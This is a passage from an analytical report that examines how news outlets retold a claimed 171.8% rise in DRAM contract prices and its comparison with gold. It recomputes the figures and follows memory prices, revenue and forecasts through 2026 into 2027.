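| Fudzilla | 6 November 2025 | Commercial Times | DRAM contract prices | Year on year, no quarter named | Demand for AI servers |
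| TweakTown | Probably November 2025 | Commercial Times | DRAM contract prices | Third quarter, year on year | AI and data centre demand |
| The FPS Review | Probably November 2025 | Commercial Times | Contract prices | Third quarter, year on year | AI demand |
| Zuhair | Probably November 2025 | None | "DRAM prices" | "This year alone" | AI demand |
| TechSpot | About 7–8 November 2025 | TrendForce | DRAM contract prices | Third quarter, year on year | Demand for AI servers |
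| 3DTested (copy) | November 2025 | Unnamed reports | Desktop memory sticks | Year on year | New AI data centres |
| Ngo | 8 January 2026 | TrendForce | DRAM contract prices | Third quarter, year on year | AI boom |

The stories agree most closely on the cause, but their explanation fits the autumn shortage of DDR5 better than the summer rise in DDR4.

### What changed in the retelling

A rise "this year alone" should be measured from the last price of 2024. The DDR4 8Gb chip cost $1.35 in December 2024 and $7.00 at the end of October 2025, a rise of 419%. If the 171.8% came from that chip, Zuhair's headline greatly understated the chip's rise during 2025. A reader who took the headline to mean all DRAM would have overestimated the overall rise. The article then moves straight to spot prices, so readers could easily think that spot prices rose by 172%.

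A December Reuters report, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), was more careful because it gave a starting month and didn't apply the rise to all DRAM. It said TrendForce had found that prices in "some segments" had more than doubled since February.

Some reports also confused gigabits with gigabytes. TweakTown reports that the contract price of "16GB" DDR5 memory went from $7–8 in September to $13, and The FPS Review gives nearly the same prices for "16 GB modules". These prices make sense only for a 16-gigabit chip, which holds two gigabytes. Tobey Gonnerman, president of the chip distributor Fusion Worldwide, told Reuters that Samsung's contract price for a 32-gigabyte DDR5 module was $149 in September, according to Tuoi Tre News. If 16 gigabytes had cost $8, that module should have cost about $16. The sixteen 16-gigabit chips needed for 32 gigabytes would cost $112–128 at $7–8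 each, which is most of the module's price.

The claims about halted orders also became stronger as outlets repeated them. Han reported for DigiTimes, in *Samsung delays DDR5 contract pricing to mid-November as spot prices triple*, that Samsung had stopped setting contract prices for DDR5. TrendForce found that Samsung had largely stopped making contract offers, though some other suppliers were still quoting. TechSpot reported that some South Korean manufacturers had halted new orders because supplies were so depleted. TweakTown, relaying a Commercial Times report, described Korean makers as "completely out of stock".

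Supplies were tight. SK hynix had sold its DRAM, NAND and HBM into the following year, according to TechSpot. But a maker that expects prices to rise has a reason to delay quotes even when it has chips to sell, so a pause in pricing is weak evidence that it has none left.

Another problem with Tom's Hardware's claim that several recent increases had "compounded into" the 171.8% is that both increases it lists were for the same quarter, the fourth. The 15–20% rise comes from a DigiTimes report that NewMaxx (2025) reposted in *Memory prices surged in 4Q25, defying seasonal trends as AI drives demand* on 17 September, two weeks before the quarter began. Large American and Chinese data centre companies had agreed to pay the other increase, of up to 50%, for server memory that quarter, according to another Tom's Hardware story copied by 3DTested.

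Compounding the 20% and 50% rises would count the fourth quarter twice and still give a total rise of only 80% (1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8). Fudzilla repeated the error and made it worse by writing that the increases had "culminated" in a 171.8% rise as the market headed into the festive season.

The forecasts published with the figure also varied widely. Tom's Hardware reported that experts expected the price trend to last at least four years, the length of some supply contracts that companies had signed with Samsung and SK hynix. TweakTown reported that experts expected the supply constraints to last four years, which is a different prediction, since prices can stop rising while supply is still tight. TechSpot reported only Adata's warning that shortages would continue well into 2026. A four-year contract suggests that the buyer is worried about supply, but it is weak evidence of when prices will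 peak.

### The prices printed beside the figure

Nearly every story included an example price, most often that of a Corsair kit of two 16-gigabyte DDR5 modules. The kit's price roughly doubled in about four months. This is limited evidence for the 171.8% rise in contract prices, because it was a retail price for a newer type of memory and part of the increase came after September.

The other prices don't match the figure either:

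| Product | Market | Period | Price | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDR4 8Gb chip (reconstructed) | Contract, quarterly average | Third quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | $1.95 to $5.30 | 171.8% |
| Corsair 32GB DDR5 kit | Retail | July to early November 2025 | $91 to $183 | 101% |
| DDR5 16Gb chip | Contract | September to October 2025 | $7–8 to $13 | 63–86% |
| Samsung 32GB DDR5 module | Contract | September to November 2025 | $149 to $239 | 60% |
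| DDR5 16Gb chip | Spot, highest price of the day | Just over a week, ending in early November 2025 | $20 to $33 | 65% |
| DDR4 16Gb chip | Spot, highest price of the day | Same | $28 to $37 | 32% |

The DDR5 prices are at least from the contract market, which the 171.8% figure also covers. TweakTown calls the rise from $7–8 to $13 a 60% increase, which is roughly right if the chip started at $8. From $7 it would be 86%. The increase began when the period covered by the 171.8% figure ended, so it can't be part of that figure.

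Reported spot prices also depended on which price the writer chose. Zuhair reported that the price of a DDR5 16Gb chip had nearly doubled in a month to a record $15.50, while TechSpot, within days or weeks of that report, gave a price of $33 for the same type of chip. TechSpot used the highest price of the day, which can come from a small order by a desperate buyer. Even after further increases, the average spot price in mid-November was only about $24.40.

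The Corsair kit shows how far shop prices could fall behind chip prices. A 32-gigabyte kit needs sixteen 16-gigabit chips. They would have cost $248 at Zuhair's spot price and $208 at the October contract price, but the finished kit was selling for $183. Corsair or the retailer had presumably bought at older prices. Its price was a poor guide to what memory cost in early November, and a worse one to what PC makers had paid in the summer.

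A kit of DDR4 would be a closer match. In the comments under the Tom's Hardware story, a British reader reported paying £48 in May for two 16-gigabyte Corsair modules, of a speed typical of DDR4, that Amazon was now selling for £114, a rise of 138%. This is one shopper's account and covers only about six months, but it suggests that older memory had also become much more expensive in Britain, where American import tariffs don't apply.

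None of the stories printed a retail price for the same product and the same two quarters as the 171.8% figure, which would be needed to confirm it. Even with such a price, the shop's margin and old stock could hide much of the change.

### Whether DRAM rose faster than gold

TweakTown attributes the gold comparison to the Commercial Times, so the comparison probably came with the figure from the start. None of the stories in the table reports how much gold rose. *Gold Demand Trends Q3 2025*, a quarterly report from the World Gold Council, the gold industry's trade body, gives an average London price of $2,474.3 an ounce in the third quarter of 2024 and $3,456.5 a year later.

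3,456.5 ÷ 2,474.3 = 1.397

Gold therefore rose 39.7%. The 171.8% rise is more than four times as large. The DDR4 8Gb chip's year-on-year price rise also exceeded gold's whichever month of the quarter is used. Even in July, it was about 86%.

Gold may well have risen faster than DRAM as a whole, however, in the quarter when, according to the headlines, DRAM outpaced it. The industry's revenue and shipments imply that the average DRAM price, including HBM, rose by at most 43%, and probably by less. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts for conventional DRAM compound to between a 9% fall and an 11% rise, though they probably missed some of the summer increase.

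One widely shared kind of retelling included badly wrong gold prices. An anonymous post on GamingLatest gives gold's rise as 88%, from $1,246 to $2,350 an ounce, over the period of the 171.8% rise in DRAM prices. Both gold prices are below the average for the third quarter of 2024. The higher one is close to the second-quarter average, which the World Gold Council's *Value of gold demand rockets with price* gives as $2,338.2.

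### A chip that dates and a metal that doesn't

Starting the comparison in the third quarter of 2024 makes DRAM's price rise look larger relative to gold's. DDR4 was cheap that quarter, and its price fell 17% in September, while gold was already expensive, averaging 28% more than a year earlier.

If the comparison starts in August 2021, the result reverses, and gold easily outpaces the DDR4 8Gb chip. The chip's price was only 29% higher in the third quarter of 2025 than in August 2021. Gold would have risen by the same percentage only if it had cost about $2,680 an ounce in August 2021, and its quarterly average didn't reach that level until early 2025.

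A reader of the Tom's Hardware story objected to the comparison, arguing that memory, unlike gold, loses its value within two generations. That is broadly right over long periods. One commenter on Slashdot's summary recalled paying $200 for 32 kilobytes of memory. Another had recently paid $200 for a 32-gigabyte module and thought the price outrageous. The second purchase bought about a million times as much memory, ignoring inflation.

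Refiners can melt down old gold of any age and sell it again as gold, whereas a DDR4 module is useful only to someone with a machine that takes DDR4. According to the World Gold Council, recycled gold made up 344 of the 1,313 tonnes supplied in the third quarter of 2025, or 26%.

DDR4 became more expensive than DDR5 in 2025, which seemed to contradict the objection. But part of that rise came from last orders for older machines, and that demand will disappear as the machines go out of use. Gold rose for other reasons, mainly heavy buying by investors, who added 222 tonnes in the quarter through exchange-traded funds, which hold gold and sell shares in it.

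The difference also undermines GamingLatest's conclusion that memory had been a better investment than gold. Ordinary investors can buy gold at close to the market price and sell it at any time, but they can't buy chips at the contract price. Somebody who bought the Corsair kit in July could have sold it at a profit in November, but the 171.8% rise in contract prices was not a return available to that buyer.

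Ngo's article goes further, quoting an industry insider who compared memory with Shanghai property. A 256-gigabyte DDR5 server module cost more than 40,000 yuan ($5,716), so 100 came to 4 million yuan, more than the price of quite a few homes in the city. The comparison depends largely on the choice of 100 modules.

### Value by weight in August 2026

A different comparison with gold appeared in August 2026. TrendForce's *South Korea’s DRAM Prices Reportedly Soar* (2026) cites a report by the Korean business news site Chosun Biz, based on trade data. South Korea's exports of DRAM chips, excluding modules, sold for $92,183 a kilogram in the first twenty days of August, enough to buy roughly 620 grams of gold. Slashdot's *Memory Prices Climb 500% In 12 Months* (2026) quotes a similar estimate from Tom's Hardware that mainstream DRAM chips were worth more than half as much per kilogram as gold.

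This comparison uses two prices from the same date, so a low starting point can't distort it. It can also be used to test the November 2025 headlines in which DRAM surged "past" gold or its price. The Korean export price rose 401% in the year to August 2026, which puts it at about $18,400 a kilogram in August 2025. Gold averaged about $111,000 a kilogram that quarter, so a kilogram of DRAM would have bought about 166 grams of gold. DRAM was still cheaper than gold by weight in August 2026, after another year of steep increases.

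Weight is an odd way to measure memory, since buyers pay for capacity. Chosun Biz noted that the capacity of a mainstream chip had doubled from 8 to 16 gigabits. If a kilogram of chips holds twice as many bits, its price can double while the price per gigabyte stays the same.

Chosun Biz also reports that the export price had risen 12.5-fold since its low three years and seven months earlier, while gold had risen 2.4-fold. That starting point again favours memory, because in early 2023 the makers were in their worst downturn for more than a decade. But even if the capacity of each kilogram doubled over the period, the price per gigabyte would still have risen about 6.3-fold, much more than gold. The export data covers many kinds of DRAM chip, so memory's lead over gold in 2026 doesn't depend on the price of a single product.

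## The same measures a year later, in the third quarter of 2026

In the third quarter of 2026, conventional DRAM cost at least five times as much as a year earlier, a rise of about 400% or more. The 171.8% figure therefore badly understates the rise in DRAM prices as of late 2026. The increase had also spread across the market. In 2025 the price of one older chip had probably risen far more than the rest, but a year later its increase was roughly in line with that of all other DRAM except HBM.

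### TrendForce's ranges and industry revenue

Multiplying TrendForce's four quarterly ranges, as was done for 2025, gives the change over the year. DRAMeXchange's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) has the final range for the first quarter of 2026 and a forecast for the second. The latest revenue figures come from TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* and from TechPowerUp's *Global DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 24.5% QoQ in 3Q26*, which reprints a TrendForce release of 1 December.

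| Quarter | Conventional DRAM contract prices | Status of the range | DRAM revenue | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | +45 to +50% | Final | $53.58 billion | +29.4% |
| Q1 2026 | +93 to +98% | Final | $97.0 billion | +81% |
| Q2 2026 | +58 to +63% | Forecast, 1 June | $154.73 billion | +59.5% |
| Q3 2026 | +13 to +18% | Estimate, early October | $192.6 billion | +24.5% |

Low: 1.45 × 1.93 × 1.58 × 1.13 = 5.00, a rise of 400%

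High: 1.50 × 1.98 × 1.63 × 1.18 = 5.71, a rise of 471%

The last two ranges are provisional. The second-quarter range is probably close, because TrendForce published it with only a month left in the quarter, and Tom's Hardware's *Memory price surge begins to cool as consumers hit affordability limit* later put the actual rise at roughly 60%.

The range of 13–18% for the third quarter may be too low. Revenue rose 24.5%, so prices could have risen by that much only if makers shipped 6–10% more memory. Counterpoint estimates that shipments grew about 4%. TrendForce also raised its third-quarter forecast for PC memory from 15–20% to 18–23%, according to Notebookcheck's *DDR4 now costs 8.6× more than it did 10 years ago*.

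Server memory rose by a similar amount. TrendForce estimated in August 2026 that server memory contract prices had risen 64% in the second half of 2025 and would rise about 270% in 2026. Together, those increases would put the price at the end of 2026 at 6.1 times its mid-2025 level. TrendForce forecast a rise of 3–8% for both the first and last quarters of that period. Excluding those two rises, the price in the third quarter of 2026 was 5.2 to 5.7 times as high as a year earlier. All these numbers come from one firm, so they are not independent checks.

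### Checks from shipments and Korean exports

Revenue of $192.6 billion is 4.65 times the $41.4 billion of a year earlier. Unless shipments fell, the average price rose by no more than that factor.

Counterpoint put third-quarter revenue at just under $200 billion, up 369%, and TechRadar reports the firm's estimate that shipments grew by about 4%. If both are changes on the year, the average price was about 4.5 times as high:

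4.69 ÷ 1.04 = 4.51

But TechRadar also describes the 4% as growth "in the quarter", which could mean growth since the second quarter. If so, shipments probably rose more than 4% over the year. If they rose 10%, for instance, the average price would be 4.3 times as high.

The growth of smaller makers is one reason to think that shipments grew faster. Subtracting the three big companies and Taiwan's Nanya, Winbond and PSMC from TrendForce's industry total leaves about $2.6 billion for everyone else in the third quarter of 2025 and $18.8 billion a year later. This sevenfold increase is much larger than the industry's, and some of it probably came from extra output at Chinese factories.

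The Korean export price per kilogram, up 401% in August 2026, points to a slightly larger rise. TrendForce reports from the same customs data that the value of the chips exported in the first twenty days of that month rose 504.8%, to $9.8 billion. South Korea therefore exported about 21% more DRAM by weight.

Because chips had become denser, the price per gigabyte rose by less than 401%, though the customs figures don't show how much less. If a kilogram held 10% more memory than a year earlier, the price per gigabyte would be 4.6 times as high, close to Counterpoint's result.

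### Why contract prices rose more than revenue

TrendForce's figures put contract prices at 5.0 to 5.7 times their level a year earlier and DRAM revenue at 4.65 times. Almost all of that gap opened in the fourth quarter of 2025, when contract prices rose by 45–50% and revenue by only 29%, probably because makers were still delivering memory at prices agreed earlier. Over the next three quarters, contract prices rose to 3.4 to 3.8 times their fourth-quarter level and revenue to 3.6 times.

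Revenue didn't catch up as the old deals ran out, so something besides those deals must have held it back. HBM is the best candidate, since TrendForce's revenue figures include it and the conventional DRAM ranges don't.

HBM prices fell while ordinary memory prices soared. *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26*, from ICT Business, reports Counterpoint's finding that HBM prices were lower in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier because HBM3E had become cheaper and its successor, HBM4, was late. HBM contracts also kept makers from matching the market price, according to TrendForce research described in Zafar's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms*. By then, a wafer of some kinds of DDR5 was earning more than a wafer of HBM, the reverse of early 2025.

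Demand had also changed, because cloud providers were adding general-purpose servers, which use ordinary modules, as the focus of AI work moved from training models to running them. TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* describes a shift, driven by AI agents, from about one central processor for every four AI processors to one for each.

A rough calculation shows that HBM could account for the whole gap. TechRadar reports that HBM revenue nearly doubled but its share of DRAM revenue fell. This must be a year-on-year comparison, because a doubling in one quarter would have raised HBM's share. Suppose HBM brought in $20 of every $100 of DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2025. A year later, that $100 had grown to $469, including about $40 from HBM. Revenue from other DRAM had therefore risen from $80 to $429, a factor of 5.4. HBM's share in 2025 is uncertain, but a starting share of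 15% gives a factor of 5.2 and a share of 25% gives 5.6. Even after allowing for some growth in shipments, these results fit TrendForce's contract prices well.

The makers' revenues show the same pattern. Samsung's DRAM revenue was 5.4 times what it had been a year earlier. The multiple was 4.0 for SK hynix, which sells proportionally more HBM, and 6.7 for Nanya, which makes mostly older types of memory. Micron's was only 3.7, but TrendForce's figure for its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 may be too high, since it is hard to reconcile with Micron's own results.

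### Long-term contracts with price limits

From the second quarter of 2026, some large buyers signed multi-year agreements that capped the price. DRAMeXchange's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) reports that several American cloud providers had such deals by July. Buyers get a promised supply and some protection from further rises, while makers get predictable income, which TrendForce noted would help pay for new factories and research.

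By December, nearly half of contracted memory was subject to a price ceiling, TechPowerUp reports. An average price rise therefore combines customers whose prices are capped with customers whose prices aren't. In the extreme case where prices for half of all sales can't rise at all, an average increase of 10–15% requires the other half to pay 20–30% more. DRAMeXchange expected further increases in server memory prices to come mainly from customers without long-term deals, and from extra orders by customers who had them. That is roughly what happened in the third quarter, when American cloud providers finished negotiating their agreements and then ordered more modules.

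TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis* cites long-term contracts as one reason SK hynix's prices had lagged behind its rivals'. In the third quarter, however, SK hynix's average price rose the most among the three big makers, after it raised prices sharply for cloud providers. A contract's price ceiling evidently still allows large increases when the agreed price starts well below it, or when the customer wants more than the contract covers.

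PC makers seem to have paid well above the average. Counterpoint put the average price of all DRAM at $1.90 per gigabit, while a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip cost $48 in September, or $3.00 per gigabit. The benchmark DDR4 chip was even more expensive.

### The DDR4 8Gb chip again

The average contract price of the DDR4 8Gb chip was $25 in August 2026, up 4.17% on July, according to Notebookcheck, so the July price was $24. TechRadar gives $27.50 for October, 5.8% more than in September, which makes the September price $26. The same sum that probably produced the 171.8% can therefore be repeated:

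| Month | 2025 | 2026 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | $3.90 | $24.00 (derived) | 515% |
| August | $5.70 (estimate) | $25.00 | 339% |
| September | $6.30 | $26.00 (derived) | 313% |
| Average of the three months | $5.30 | $25.00 | 372% |
| October | $7.00 | $27.50 | 293% |

The current equivalent of 171.8% is therefore about 372%. August's rise doesn't independently check the reconstruction, because the $5.70 estimate for August 2025 came partly from the Edaily headline comparing the two Augusts. The July comparison is more reliable because Asia Economy reported the July 2025 price directly.

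The year-on-year increase in the chip's price shrank from 515% in July to 293% in October, even though the price set records in August and October. The increase shrank because the price had risen by more than half between July and September 2025, which raised the base for comparison.

In its headline, Notebookcheck puts the $25 price at 8.6 times the price in June 2016, when TrendForce began tracking the chip. The $25 price is 18.5 times the $1.35 price of early 2025.

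The spot price of the same chip was $42.08 in July 2026, 75% above the contract price, according to Mobius Materials' *inside the memory supercycle second act*, which takes its prices from TrendForce's weekly bulletins. Few chips were sold at such prices. In mid-August TrendForce described buyers and sellers as far apart and trading as subdued.

Side by side, the measures for the two years look like this:

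| Measure | Year to Q3 2025 | Year to Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DDR4 8Gb contract price, quarterly average | +171.8% (reconstructed) | +372% |
| Conventional DRAM contract prices, TrendForce's ranges compounded | −9 to +11% | +400 to +471% |
| DRAM revenue, TrendForce | +59% | +365% |
| Average DRAM price, from revenue and shipments | At most +43% | About +350%, or somewhat less |

In the year to the third quarter of 2026, the DDR4 chip's price rose a little less than that of conventional DRAM as a whole, partly because DDR4 was already expensive when the year began, whereas DDR5 had further to rise. TechRadar, citing Fortune, reports that the contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose about 450%, from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. The starting price is in doubt because TweakTown had reported $13 for the same kind of chip in autumn 2025, which would make the rise 269%.

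### Why prices rose more slowly in late 2026

TrendForce forecast that conventional DRAM prices would rise by 10–15% in the fourth quarter of 2026, after increases of about 95% and 60% in the first two quarters of the year. Deals reported so far are in line with that forecast. Eastmoney's *DRAM连续10个月刷新最高价* (2026), a Chinese report of 3 December, puts the quarterly rise at just over 10% and says that some buyers had begun to buy less.

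In dollars, prices were rising at least as fast as in the fourth quarter of 2025. Memory that cost $100 in the third quarter of 2025 went up by $45–50 in the following quarter. A year later the same memory cost $500–571, so a rise of 10–15% adds $50–86.

The percentages were smaller partly because of the price ceilings and partly because memory makers had already built expected increases into their second-quarter prices. Server makers were also short of CPUs in the spring, so machines took longer to assemble and American cloud providers accumulated memory they couldn't yet install. Some buyers switched from 96 or 128 GB modules to 32 or 64 GB ones.

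PC and phone makers had meanwhile reached the limit of what they could pay. In July, DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast higher retail prices for laptops and phones, and fewer sales of both. TrendForce expected laptop shipments to fall 10.5% in 2026, according to Notebookcheck. Yet PC makers kept buying memory because they feared even tighter supply in 2027, and some tried to build up more than ten weeks' stock. Some suppliers charged them 23–28% more in August contracts.

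None of this means that memory had become plentiful. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expected the leading makers to supply 30–50% less DRAM over the next two or three quarters. This forecast probably describes supply to customers outside the server market. It can hardly describe total output, since TrendForce expected shipments to grow in the fourth quarter as makers added capacity.

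Including HBM raised TrendForce's forecast for the fourth quarter to 15–20%. In the third quarter, including it had lowered the estimate to 8–13%.

### Memory's share of cloud spending

TrendForce's estimate that memory would take 47% of the big cloud providers' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027 came with a forecast that this spending would grow by 98% in the first year and another 50% in the second. For every $100 that the providers spent in 2025, the estimates imply:

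| Year | Total | Memory | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $198 | $93 | $105 |
| 2027 | $297 | $202 | $95 |

Spending on memory would more than double in 2027, and spending on everything else, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would fall by about 10%. Most of the increase in memory spending would come from higher prices. TrendForce expected the supply of server memory and HBM to grow by only 27% in 2027, and HBM contract prices to rise by 70–140%.

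Cloud providers seem unlikely to spend less on everything else while taking 27% more memory, so the 68% share may be too high. TrendForce suggested that they might raise their budgets again or put less memory in each machine, and either would lower the share. But they can raise budgets only so far. DRAMeXchange's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) notes that some were already spending more cash than they brought in, and calls cloud providers' response to high memory prices a key uncertainty for 2027.

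### The outlook for 2027 and the new factories

TrendForce expects prices to keep rising through 2027, but more slowly. At an event in Seoul on 18 November, it forecast that conventional DRAM prices would rise 5–10% in the first quarter, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two quarters, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). These increases would leave prices 8–31% higher at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. Counterpoint expects prices to stabilise around the middle of 2027.

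TechRadar cites a TrendForce report of 6 November that seems to contradict this, forecasting that price increases will speed up in the first quarter of 2027. The two forecasts may cover different products. HBM prices were due to rise steeply in 2027, so an average price that includes HBM could rise faster while increases for conventional DRAM slow down.

In May 2026 TrendForce forecast DRAM revenue of $618.7 billion for 2026 and $903.3 billion for 2027, a rise of 46%. The 2026 forecast already looks too low, because the industry took in $444 billion in the first nine months and would reach $637 billion even if the fourth quarter only matched the third. Four quarters like the third quarter of 2026 would bring in $770 billion, so most of the growth forecast for 2027 had already happened by September 2026.

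New factories are unlikely to bring prices down before 2028. DRAMeXchange reports that several makers plan to open new capacity in 2027, but that building the factories and installing equipment will delay any meaningful increase in production until the second half of that year. Making the chips then takes months, so TrendForce doesn't expect substantial output until 2028. HBM will also absorb part of the new capacity. TrendForce put the shortfall in DRAM supply at only about 1–2% of demand in 2026 and expected it to widen in 2027. Prices rose fivefold despite the small shortfall, which suggests that the richest buyers would pay almost anything to avoid going without, and that high prices had already driven others out of the market.

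Some of the new plants will open even later. Mobius Materials reports that SK hynix approved 54.3 trillion won of investment on 7 August 2026, and that the first cleanroom built with that money will be ready in June 2029.

TrendForce does expect contract prices to fall in the longer term. In its bulletin of 12 August 2026, it warns that the makers' large expansions will put pressure on prices and reduce the industry's revenue, though the public summary gives no year. Chinese factories could make this happen sooner, since EconoTimes reports that most of the capacity planned in China should be available within two years.
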